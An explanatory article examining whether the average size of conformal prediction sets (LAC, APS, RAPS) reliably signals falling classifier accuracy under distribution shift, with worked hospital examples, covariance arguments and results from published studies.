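# Does average conformal set size track accuracy loss under distribution shift?

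## What are conformal prediction sets, and why might their size warn of falling accuracy?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces this single label with a prediction set, which holds all the labels that remain plausible for that input. The method builds the sets so that they contain the true label at a rate the user fixes beforehand, often 90%. A clear photograph may get one label and a murky one six. Some practitioners track the mean set size, the average number of labels per set. If it grows, they suspect that the classifier has become less accurate.

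Set size is an appealing warning sign when labels are missing. A hospital might buy a model for reading chest scans that was trained and tested elsewhere. The hospital's scanners are different and its patients are older, so nobody knows whether the model is still as accurate (accuracy is the share of scans whose most probable label is the true one). Measuring accuracy requires confirmed diagnoses, which come from biopsies and follow-up visits months later, or for many patients never come. Banks have the same problem with loans, which can take years to go bad. But the hospital has the model's output from the first day, and it can compute prediction sets from that output without any diagnoses.

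### Building a prediction set

Most applications use *split* conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It needs a trained model and some labelled examples that played no part in the training, the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure roughly like this:

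1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the model's probability for that label.
2. Compute the score of the *true* label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold.
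4. For a new input, put into the set every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the hospital has nine calibration scans, five possible diagnoses and a target of 80%, so α = 0.2. The model gave the true diagnoses probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.61, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.08. Each scan's score is one minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.92. Since ⌈(9 + 1) × 0.8⌉ = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.80. A diagnosis therefore enters the set if its score is at most 0.80, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20.

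The "+ 1" is the finite-sample correction, which counts the new scan as a tenth draw alongside the nine. It hardly matters with large samples, but it does here. At a target of 95%, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, and there are only nine, so the only safe set is the full list of diagnoses.

### Three scores, three sizes

This example uses the score from LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier), which some papers call THR or TPS. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, applying a single cut-off τ to all of them and keeping the labels that reach it gives the smallest average set for a given coverage. For a new scan with probabilities 0.52, 0.24, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.04 for diagnoses A to E, the cut-off τ = 0.20 gives the set {A, B}.

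LAC sets can also be empty. If calibration had produced τ = 0.6, the set for this scan would have contained no diagnosis. Sadinle and colleagues expect empty sets when the required coverage is low, when the classes are well separated, or when an anomalous input fits none of the known classes. The last case matters for monitoring because an empty set lowers the average set size when it should rise.

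Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) point out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that a single cut-off also makes coverage uneven across inputs, even if the model's probabilities are right, because it treats an input with one near-certain label the same way as an input whose probability is spread almost evenly. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds labels from the most probable down until their summed probability reaches a cut-off. With perfect probabilities, that cut-off could be 1 − α, but no real model has those, so calibration sets it.

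The APS score of a true label is its own probability plus that of every label ranked above it. On the first six of the same nine scans, the true diagnosis ranked first, so its score equals its probability. Suppose it ranked second on the seventh scan, behind a diagnosis at 0.48 (score 0.93), second on the eighth, behind one at 0.70 (score 0.90), and third on the ninth, behind two whose probabilities total 0.89 (score 0.97). The eighth smallest of the nine scores is 0.95, which becomes the threshold. For the new scan, the running totals are 0.52, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.96, so the set is {A, B, C, D}. This follows the version in Angelopoulos and Bates's introduction, which keeps the label that takes the total past the threshold and so never returns an empty set. The randomised original by Romano and colleagues sometimes drops that last label to hit the target coverage exactly, so its set can be empty.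 In their example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 50%, this happens one time in six.

APS sets get large when there are many labels. A model with a thousand classes gives hundreds of them tiny probabilities, in an order that is mostly noise, and APS has to include many of these labels to reach its total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) introduced regularised APS (RAPS) in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*. RAPS adds a penalty of λ to a label's score for each place it ranks below position k_reg. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, RAPS cut the average set size for one network (ResNet-152) from 10.4 labels to 2.11 at the same 90% coverage.

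With λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, the penalty raises only the ninth calibration scan's score, from 0.97 to 1.07, and the cut-off stays at 0.95. The new scan's third diagnosis now brings the total to 0.89 + 0.1 = 0.99, which is past the cut-off, so the set is {A, B, C}.

For the same scan and calibration sample, the prediction set has two labels under LAC, four under APS and three under RAPS. A monitoring team therefore can't interpret a mean set size without knowing which score produced it and what its usual value was. For example, an average of ten labels is ordinary for APS on ImageNet but would be very strange for LAC.

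### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label, and conformal prediction guarantees that it will be at least 1 − α. If the new scan is drawn in the same way as the nine calibration scans, its true-label score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score, so the set contains the true diagnosis. Coverage is therefore 8/10, which meets the 80% target. When no two scores tie, coverage also cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1).

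The coverage guarantee holds even when the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates note that scores made of pure random noise would still give valid sets, though useless ones. But a poor model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, so set size might carry information about accuracy.

The guarantee is an average in two senses, the first of which is over calibration samples. Nine scans could happen to be easy ones, and true coverage varies around 80% from one set of nine to another, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

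Coverage is also averaged over inputs, which causes more trouble. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a milder case from a simulation with five classes, where a tenth of the inputs come from a shifted and more ambiguous source. Standard conformal sets reach 90% coverage overall and have some of the smallest average sizes of the methods compared, but their coverage on the shifted inputs is well below 90%. A team that looked only at overall coverage and mean size would have thought this was the best method.

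The formal name for "a draw like the others" is exchangeability. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. If the calibration scans and the new scans were shuffled together, no one should be able to tell which were which. This condition is hard to meet when the new scans come from a different hospital.

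### How data shift

Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Four kinds of shift appear repeatedly in research on set size.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs; the relation between input and label stays the same | A team calibrates an image model on morning photographs and runs it in the afternoon, in different light |
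| Corruption shift | The quality of the inputs, through noise, blur, weather or contrast | ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with artificial damage at five levels of severity |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups that were all present before | A disease model calibrated on half infants and half adults meets patients of whom 95% are adults |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and label | A clinic revises its diagnostic criteria, and scans that used to count as healthy now count as early disease |

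The boundaries between these categories are loose. The first and third examples both come from Angelopoulos and Bates, who also classify the example of infants and adults as covariate shift, because a given scan still indicates the same disease. A change in how often each label occurs, as in flu season, is usually called label shift. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) defines it as the reverse of covariate shift, with only the class frequencies changing while the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed.

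Each of these breaks exchangeability, which the guarantee requires. The procedure still produces sets, and nothing in a set shows that the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

### Why larger sets might mean lower accuracy

Set size might warn of falling accuracy because the model spreads its probability over more labels on a hard input, so more labels enter the set. Applying the thresholds above to two more scans shows this effect.

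| Probabilities for diagnoses A to E | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.52, 0.24, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.13, 0.10 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given 30% are right 30% of the time, its top answer is right 96% of the time on scans like the first and 30% on scans like the last. A hospital that receives more of the last kind will then see its mean set size rise as its accuracy falls, but this argument depends entirely on the probabilities being calibrated.

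Angelopoulos and Bates write that the size of a single input's set is "an indicator of the model's certainty", and Angelopoulos and colleagues found that RAPS sets are smaller for easy images than for hard ones. Monitoring, however, compares average set sizes over whole batches after a shift, when the calibration data no longer represent the inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates make their remark about data from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it does not by itself justify using average set size to monitor accuracy under shift.

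Researchers and practitioners already propose using conformal prediction to monitor models for distribution shift. *Engineering Uncertainty Representations to Monitor Distribution Shifts*, an academic proposal for monitoring models on unlabelled data, feeds conformal results into a decision tree that identifies the regions where a model is uncertain. *Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS*, a guide for banks and insurers from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the most explicit advice. Labels in that industry arrive weeks or months late, so the guide suggests tracking mean set size, which needs no labels. It recommends a statistical check on the inputs as the main detector, with set size alongside it, which "rises as an output-side symptom of drift". It advises users to set an automatic alarm on set size and to recalibrate once they have confirmed that the data have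 drifted.

The guide includes a demonstration in which Llama 3 8B, a small language model, answers four-option multiple-choice questions in econometrics, marketing, management and sociology. Calibrating LAC on 306 questions for 90% coverage put the cut-off at a probability of 0.15. The model was then tested on three batches of questions, with 40 difficult ones added to the last.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3, with difficult questions |
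|---|---|---|---|
| Mean set size | 1.62 | 1.70 | 2.28 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 77.4% | 62.1% |
| Coverage | 93.9% | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Set size and accuracy move in opposite directions, as expected from the advice. Set size is also informative for single inputs. In the first batch, the model was right on 94.1% of the questions with a one-label set and 59.6% of those with a larger set.

The third batch is weak evidence for the alarm, though, because AWS picked its 40 difficult questions by the model's own low confidence. Low confidence over four options means fairly even probabilities, which put several options above 0.15, so the sets in that batch were bound to grow. The demonstration doesn't test a batch that is hard for the model but doesn't lower its confidence. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the monitoring library DataEval, warns that detectors built on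 model uncertainty can miss a shift if the model stays confident while its answers are wrong.

The same selection probably explains why coverage held. AWS takes the 92.2% as a sign that the conformal guarantee was maintained, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a batch containing hand-picked questions. The sets happened to grow enough to include the right answers.

### Fixed threshold or recalibration

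What mean set size can reveal depends on whether the threshold is kept or recalibrated when the data change. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* that the procedure needs no further labels once the calibration data are in hand. The hospital on its first day is in this situation, with a fixed threshold. The coverage guarantee no longer holds, so coverage can fall. Recalibrating means setting a new threshold with labelled data from the new distribution. Coverage then returns to its target, and the sets become as large as needed to maintain it.

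Two studies of the same network on the same pair of datasets show how much the options differ. The makers of ImageNet-V2 collected its photographs to match ImageNet as closely as they could, but models do worse on it. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, drops from about 76% on ImageNet to about 63% on ImageNet-V2.

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, kept the ImageNet threshold. With APS, coverage fell from 0.899 to 0.863 and mean set size rose from 9.06 to 15.80, a factor of about 1.7. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrated on labelled ImageNet-V2 images. Their APS coverage stayed at 0.90 while mean set size rose from 12.3 to 32.3, a factor of 2.6, and their RAPS sets tripled from 2.57 labels to 7.80. The factors are only roughly comparable, because the starting sizes differ,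 partly because Angelopoulos and colleagues first rescaled the network's probabilities and used the randomised version of APS. A larger increase after recalibration makes sense, since the shift lowers coverage as well as enlarging the sets when the threshold is fixed, and recalibration restores that coverage by enlarging the sets further.

Recalibrated set size is therefore the stronger signal of falling accuracy, but it is nearly useless for monitoring. Recalibration requires labels from the new distribution, and anyone who has those can count the model's errors directly.

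Several methods adapt conformal prediction to distribution shift. Weighted conformal prediction handles covariate shift without new labels by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, but it requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) handles a distribution that keeps changing, but it needs the true label after each prediction. Kasa and colleagues use neither labels nor a model of the shift. They measure how spread out the network's probabilities are on the new data and, when the spread is large, multiply every probability by a common factor so that more labels clear the old threshold. This improves coverage on most of their datasets, though without a guarantee. Because these sets grow by design whenever the probabilities flatten, their growth is not independent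 evidence that anything has gone wrong.

Watching set size would therefore be useful only when the threshold is fixed. In that case, coverage can change, so the sets don't have to grow when the model gets worse. Whether they grow depends entirely on the probabilities the model produces for inputs unlike those used to set the threshold.

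## What must be true for set size to grow when accuracy falls?

With a fixed threshold, the size of a prediction set depends only on the input. The model assigns each label a probability, and the threshold determines which labels enter the set. Accuracy also depends on the true labels. Mean set size can therefore grow as accuracy falls only if the shift brings in inputs that the model gets wrong more often and also gives larger sets.

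Mean set size doesn't respond to concept shift, because concept shift changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. Suppose a clinic revises its diagnostic criteria, and 8% of its scans, all of which the model used to get right, now have a different correct diagnosis. If accuracy was 90%, it falls to 82%. But the scans look the same as before, so the model gives each of them the same set and the mean set size doesn't change. A different score or threshold wouldn't help, and neither would any other statistic that uses only the inputs and the model's output.

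### Covariate shift

*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes covariate shift with a weight w(x), which is the frequency of the input x in the new data divided by its frequency in the original data. A weight of 4 means the input has become four times as common. The weights average 1 over the original data.

Any average over the new data is then a weighted average over the original data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this identity to estimate errors on shifted data from the old calibration examples. It works equally well for set size and accuracy. Let S(x) be the number of labels in the set for x, and A(x) the chance that the model's top label for x is right. The mean set size was E[S] before the shift and is E[wS] after it, where E stands for the average over the original data. Because E[w] = 1, the difference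 E[wS] − E[S] equals E[wS] − E[w]E[S], which is the covariance of w and S. The same step works for A, which covariate shift leaves unchanged for each input:

- change in mean set size = Cov(w, S)
- change in accuracy = Cov(w, A)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So the average set grows if the inputs that become more common tend to have large sets, and accuracy falls if the model tends to get those inputs wrong. If the relation between input and label changes too, accuracy also changes by the average change in A over the new inputs, but average set size has no corresponding term.

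Subpopulation shift is the simplest example. Group B's share of the inputs rises from 10% to 40%, and the model is less accurate on group B than on group A. The last column shows the same calculation with smaller sets for group B.

| | Accuracy | Mean set size | Mean set size if B's sets are small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 70% | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Everyone, B at 10% | 92.5% | 1.18 | 1.095 |
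| Everyone, B at 40% | 85% | 1.42 | 1.08 |

With two groups, each covariance is the change in B's share, 0.3, times the difference between the groups in accuracy or mean set size. Accuracy changes by 0.3 × (70 − 95) = −7.5 points in both versions. Mean set size changes by 0.3 × (1.9 − 1.1) = +0.24 in the first version and by 0.3 × (1.05 − 1.1) = −0.015 in the second. Mean set size and accuracy move in opposite directions if and only if the less accurate group has the larger sets on average.

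The coverage guarantee doesn't ensure this, because it is an average over both groups. A set can contain the true label only if the top label is right or the set holds at least two labels. If none of B's sets are empty and their mean size is 1.05, at most 5% of them hold two or more labels, so B's coverage can exceed its accuracy by at most five points, which caps it at 75%. If A's coverage is 97.5% and B's is 75%, overall coverage is just over 95% when B makes up 10% of the inputs, which meets a 95% target. When B's share reaches 40%, coverage falls to 88.5% and average set size falls slightly.

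With more than two groups, it isn't even enough for every less accurate group to have larger sets. Take three kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Set size | Accuracy | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Hard | 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Very hard | 10 | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 67%, but the mean set size also falls, from 3.0 to 2.4. The very hard inputs have such large sets that halving their number lowers the mean despite the other changes. This could realistically happen with APS on a task with a thousand classes, where a few inputs can have sets of several hundred labels. The share of sets with more than one label would have tracked the accuracy loss better here, since it rises from 40% to 60%.

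For mean set size and accuracy to move in opposite directions under every covariate shift, accuracy must drop by the same amount with each additional label, so that A(x) = c − k·S(x) for some positive k, where A(x) is the accuracy at input x and S(x) is the size of its set. Under any other relation, some reweighting of the inputs lowers accuracy without changing the mean set size, and a small adjustment to that reweighting lowers both. No real classifier fits this linear relation exactly, because accuracy can't drop below zero and two inputs with sets of the same size are rarely equally hard.

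For many shifts, a weaker set of three conditions is enough. First, the model must be less accurate on average on inputs with larger sets. Second, the larger the set size, the more its frequency after the shift must have risen relative to its frequency before. Third, among inputs with sets of the *same* size, the shift must not increase the share that the model gets wrong. A team can check the first condition, which held in Amazon's demonstration with multiple-choice questions, on its calibration data. It can check the second without labels by comparing how often each set size occurs before and after the shift, but checking the third requires labels from the new data. For example, a shift that replaces easy one-label inputs with one-label inputs on which the model is confidently wrong lowers accuracy without changing the distribution of set sizes.

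The covariance formulas also require that the new inputs could have occurred in the original data, because otherwise no finite weight exists. ImageNet contains practically no photographs covered in heavy static, and reweighting clean photographs cannot produce one. Under corruption shift, whether sets grow as accuracy falls depends on how the model's probabilities change on unfamiliar inputs and how the score converts those probabilities into sets.

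### How the score shapes the response

Even if the model loses confidence on the new inputs and spreads its probability over more labels, whether the sets grow depends on the conformal score.

Since probabilities sum to one, at most 1/τ labels can reach LAC's cut-off τ. At τ = 0.20, a set can hold at most five labels, and it is empty when the model spreads its probability evenly over six or more. APS behaves differently, as the following table shows for a model with ten possible diagnoses and the thresholds from the hospital example (0.20 for LAC and 0.95 for APS).

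| Model spreads its probability evenly over | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 diagnosis | 1 | 1 |
| 3 diagnoses | 3 | 3 |
| 5 diagnoses | 5 | 5 |
| 6 diagnoses | 0 | 6 |
| 10 diagnoses | 0 | 10 |

As uncertainty grows, LAC sets first get larger and then become empty. A moderate shift could therefore raise the mean set size, and a severe one could bring it back to normal or below. Real probabilities are not perfectly even, so the mean would drop less abruptly, but no set can contain more than 1/τ labels.

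The reversal needs more than 1/τ possible labels. Amazon's demonstration had four answer options and a cut-off τ of 0.15. Even a model that guesses blindly gives each option a probability of 0.25, so all four enter the set. With so few options, the set can never be empty, and total uncertainty always produces the largest set. The same alarm on a model with a thousand classes could give an empty set, because a blind guess would give each class a probability of only 0.001.

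APS sets can't shrink when the probabilities flatten. Flattening means that, for every k, the k most probable labels have a smaller total probability than before, so it takes at least as many labels to reach the cut-off. RAPS sets can't shrink either, but the penalty that keeps them short also limits how much they can grow under a severe shift. With the hospital's settings (λ = 0.1, k_reg = 2 and a cut-off of 0.95), the penalty alone is 1.0 at the twelfth label, so no set can hold more than 12 labels, even if there are a thousand possible labels.

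In a task with two labels, LAC's average set size can shrink when accuracy falls. Sadinle and colleagues show that the best cut-off τ for a target coverage of 1 − α is the α-quantile of the true label's probability, which is the value that this probability falls below on a share α of inputs. With two labels, the model is right whenever the true label has a probability above 0.5. If accuracy is higher than 1 − α, the true label's probability falls below 0.5 on less than a share α of inputs, so τ must be above 0.5. Two labels can't both have a probability above 0.5, so every set holds one label or none.

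The mean set size is then the share of inputs on which the model's confidence reaches τ. If that share drops from 95% to 80% after a change of scanner, the mean set size drops from 0.95 to 0.80. An alarm triggered by larger sets would not go off, and someone who takes smaller sets as a good sign would think the model had improved.

This situation is common in medicine, where many tasks have two labels and models do well on familiar data. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images, with 97.56% accuracy on images from the training clinics. They used APS, but LAC with a 90% target would have given such a model a cut-off above 0.5, and its sets would have shrunk on average as confidence fell. A 99% target would have put the cut-off below 0.5. Every set would then hold one or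 two labels, and a loss of confidence would make the sets larger, as the usual advice assumes. So for the same model and images, the choice of target can determine whether average set size rises or falls when confidence drops.

### When coverage is held

The link between size and accuracy is tighter if coverage stays at its target, which under a shift normally requires labels from the new data. Since a set can contain the true label only if the top label is right or the set holds at least two labels,

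coverage ≤ accuracy + share of sets with two or more labels.

At 90% coverage and 60% accuracy, at least 30% of the sets must hold more than one label, whichever score the team uses. If no sets are empty, the mean set size is at least 1.3. The minimum share of sets with more than one label rises by a point for each point that accuracy falls below the coverage target, and it is zero when accuracy is above the target.

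This is only a minimum, and actual sizes can be far above it. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage with two labels. In the first, 80% of the sets hold only the right label, 10% hold only the wrong one and 10% hold both. The mean set size is 1.1, and accuracy must lie between 80% and 90%, depending on how often the model's top prediction is right in the two-label sets. In the second, 90% of the sets hold both labels and 10% hold only the wrong one. The mean set size is 1.9, and accuracy could be anything from 0% to 90%.

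#### Set size and the difficulty of the task

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, connect set size to conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), which measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. It is zero if the input settles the label, and log K if all K labels remain equally likely. Their argument adapts Fano's inequality, a classical result about decoding messages sent over a noisy channel. Imagine identifying the true label in two steps. The first is to find out whether the prediction set contains it. The second is to find it among the labels in the set or, if the set missed it, among the labels outside. The uncertainty removed in these two steps must add up to at least H(Y|X). For a large calibration sample, the simplest form of the resulting bound is

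H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α log K − (1 − α) log(1 − α) + (1 − α) log(mean set size),

where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) is the uncertainty about whether the set contains the label. Everything on the right except the mean set size is a constant, so a harder task needs larger sets. With 1,000 classes and 90% coverage, the constants add up to about 1.11 (using natural logarithms). An entropy of 2, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely labels, requires a mean set size of at least 2.7. An entropy of 3, or about 20 equally likely labels, requires at least 8.2. Below 1.11, the bound requires nothing.

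H(Y|X) is a property of the data, though, not the model. Blur that destroys the evidence in a photograph raises this entropy and lowers the best accuracy any model could reach. But a shift can also make a model misclassify images that are still clear to a person. The entropy then stays low, and only the simpler inequality between coverage and accuracy forces the sets to grow.

The bound also assumes that coverage holds and that α is below 0.5. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which applies the bound to language models, treats smaller sets as evidence of lower uncertainty only when the rate of missed labels is controlled or comparable. When a shift lowers coverage, a fixed threshold doesn't meet that condition.

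In experiments by Correia and colleagues, set size and accuracy change together when coverage is held constant. They used a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave the classifier hints about which of 20 broader categories an image belonged to, and varied the share of images that came with a hint. The prediction sets were built using LAC with a 99% coverage target.

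| Images with the hint | Accuracy | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| 10% | 72.8% | 18.1 |
| 30% | 74.8% | 15.7 |
| All | 78.7% | 10.3 |

From the bottom row of the table to the top, accuracy falls and the sets grow, as one would hope under a shift that removes information. The underlying network is the same in every row.

#### Can degraded inputs produce smaller sets?

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, point out that bounds like those of Correia and colleagues are one-sided. They prove that the reduction in mean set size from giving a model additional information lies between two measures of how informative it is, apart from errors due to the model and the calibration sample. They also prove a result about inputs that have lost information through noise or blur. For LAC, it amounts to

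mean size on degraded inputs ≥ mean size on clean inputs − (coverage lost ÷ τ) − model error,

where the model error reflects how far the model's probabilities for clean inputs are from the true ones. LAC sets based on the true probabilities strike the best possible balance between size and misses, if one miss costs as much as 1/τ additional labels. Degraded inputs can't allow a better balance, since anyone with the clean inputs could have degraded them.

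If coverage is held constant and the model's probabilities are right, degrading the inputs can't shrink the average set. Zhang and Bates prove this for sets with a threshold calibrated on the degraded inputs. The same reasoning works for a fixed threshold, but coverage can then fall, and each point lost allows a smaller average set. If τ = 0.20 and coverage falls from 90% to 60%, the mean set size could drop by up to 0.3 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5 labels without contradicting the theorem. An overconfident model has a large error term, which allows an even larger drop.

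In experiments on 11 datasets, degraded inputs sometimes seemed to give smaller prediction sets than the original inputs when the calibration sample was small. With more calibration data, this happened less often and the difference was smaller. A team that recalibrates on a few dozen labelled examples could therefore see its sets shrink by chance.

Even at the same coverage, higher accuracy doesn't guarantee smaller sets. Zhang and Bates also compared ways of choosing which input features a model may use. On a synthetic task with 40 classes, choosing features for accuracy gave 76.8% accuracy and a mean set size of 3.61, while choosing them for small sets gave 75.0% and 2.24. Coverage was 90.0% in both cases. Miscalibration doesn't explain the difference, because their synthetic tasks supply the true probabilities. The difference arises because mean set size depends on how far down the ranking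 the true label falls, while accuracy measures only whether it comes first. The true label was among the five most probable labels 95.2% of the time with the features chosen for small sets, and 91.4% of the time with those chosen for accuracy.

#### Set size and generalisation error

The bound of Correia and colleagues gives a minimum for set size, and *Generalization and Informativeness of Conformal Prediction* (Zecchin, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a maximum. The maximum depends on the model's performance on its training data, how much worse that performance can get on fresh data (the generalisation error), the calibration sample's size and the coverage target. A model that generalises well must have small sets if the calibration sample is large enough.

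The paper's classification example uses a crude score, which is 0 for the label the model predicts and 1 for every other label. If the model gets enough calibration examples right to meet the coverage target, the threshold is 0 and every set contains only the predicted label. Otherwise, the threshold is 1 and every set contains all the labels. With ten classes, a 90% target and 100 calibration examples, a model whose training accuracy is 95% after a deduction for generalisation error has a mean set size of at most about 2.1. With 200 calibration examples, the upper bound falls to about 1.1. If the accuracy after the deduction is below 90%, the bound is ten, the number of classes, so it doesn't restrict set size.

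In this example, mean set size is nearly useless as a measure of accuracy, even with recalibration. It stays close to one as accuracy falls from 99% towards 90%, then jumps to ten. With a fixed threshold, it would stay at one because every set would hold one label whatever the inputs were. Set size responds more gradually when scores are based on probabilities, but the example shows that how much of a fall in accuracy shows up in set size depends on the score.

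#### What holding coverage costs

Kasa and colleagues tested both situations on a stream of ImageNet-C images, with random kinds of corruption whose severity changed gradually between the lowest and highest levels. With the original threshold, coverage averaged 0.59 against a target of 0.90, and the mean set size was 3.1. In the worst run of 128 images, coverage was off target by 70 percentage points, yet the mean set size did not exceed 3.6 in any run of that length.

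They also ran online methods, which use the true label after each prediction to adjust the threshold. Four of these kept coverage at 0.90, with mean set sizes of 101, 117, 403 and 417 labels. A fifth averaged 145 labels but reached only 0.79 coverage. To maintain 0.90 coverage despite the network's errors, the sets had to grow to more than 30 times the size that the fixed threshold produced. The fixed-threshold sets showed almost none of this growth.

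The four successful methods had the same coverage, but the largest mean set size was about four times the smallest. Part of this difference comes from how each method adjusts its threshold. After repeated misses, a method may loosen the threshold so much that the prediction set includes most of the 1,000 labels. The largest average set size over 128 consecutive images was 455 labels for one method and 856 for another. So even when a method maintains coverage, its mean set size is hard to interpret without knowing how it does so.

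#### Two recalibrated examples from 2026

In *MRC-Net*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) trained and calibrated a plant disease classifier separately on each of three sets of leaf photographs, with a 90% coverage target.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGLD (grape leaves) | 4 | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.03 |
| PlantVillage (plain backgrounds) | 38 | 98.0% | 90.1% | 1.06 |
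| PlantDoc (natural scenes) | 28 | 38.9% | 90.8% | 2.68 |

The model with by far the lowest accuracy has by far the largest sets, as it must when coverage is held fixed. At 38.9% accuracy and 90.8% coverage, at least 52% of the PlantDoc sets had to hold more than one label. But this compares three tasks, each with its own model, so it doesn't show what happens when one model is applied to new data. The PlantDoc mean of 2.68 labels is also surprisingly small. In Zhang and Bates's feature experiment on CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher, at about 47%, but the LAC sets averaged about 12.6 labels at the same coverage. So a mean set size of 2.68 can't be converted into an accuracy without knowing the task.

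The second example does move a model to new data. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained a system on nine types of blood cell and reached about 99% accuracy on patients from the same source. Accuracy was 94% on 2,000 images from an external collection, with the outputs reduced to the five types found there. They recalibrated on half of the external images and tested on the other half. With a 95% target, 6.4% of the external sets held more than one label, compared with none of the internal sets. Most of these larger sets involved monocytes and either lymphocytes or neutrophils, pairs that the system also tended to confuse.

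These figures also show how empty sets distort mean set size. The internal sets covered 94.2% of the true labels, and no set held more than one label. Only about 1% of the top labels were wrong, so roughly 5% of the sets must have been empty, and the internal mean was about 0.95. The same calculation gives the internal means for the other two targets.

| Coverage target | Internal mean size | External mean size | External sets with two or more labels | External sets that are empty |
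|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 0.95 | at least 1.01 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | about 0.90 | at least 0.96 | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| 80% | about 0.80 | at least 0.84 | 4.0% | 19.6% |

Mean set size rises at all three targets as accuracy falls, although part of the change may come from going from nine types to five. The guaranteed rise is only 0.04 to 0.06 labels. The choice of target affects the mean more, since loosening it from 95% to 90% lowers the internal mean by about 0.05 with no change in the data.

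Mehmood and colleagues also applied the internal threshold to the external images without recalibrating. Coverage was 94.1%, compared with 94.2% on the internal images, although accuracy was about five points lower. The system was so accurate that most of the internal misses were empty sets rather than wrong answers, so stable coverage was not evidence of stable accuracy.

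## What happens to set size when images are corrupted or re-collected?

Kasa and Taylor describe their study as the first large-scale evaluation of conformal prediction under distribution shift. For each of six image networks, they set a threshold on ordinary ImageNet photographs, targeting 90% coverage, and applied it unchanged to seven other test sets. They report accuracy, coverage and mean set size, so their results show whether set size tracks accuracy loss without recalibration.

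Two of the networks are ResNets, an older convolutional design, and four are vision transformers. The two ViT models learned from a larger image collection before training on ImageNet, while the two DeiT models saw only ImageNet. Both kinds come in a small (S) and a base (B) version. Kasa and Taylor calibrated on half of the ImageNet validation images and averaged over ten random splits. They tested the networks on the other half and on these shifted sets:

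- ImageNet-V2, the photographs collected to match ImageNet
- four kinds of damage from ImageNet-C (changed contrast, changed brightness, Gaussian noise and motion blur), each averaged over five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions
- ImageNet-A, photographs that people can classify but a ResNet-50 gets wrong

One paper concludes that prediction sets grow under shift for every score and every architecture. Six networks, three scores and seven shifted datasets give 126 comparisons with the original images. Accuracy falls in all 126, but mean set size rises in 109 and falls in 17.

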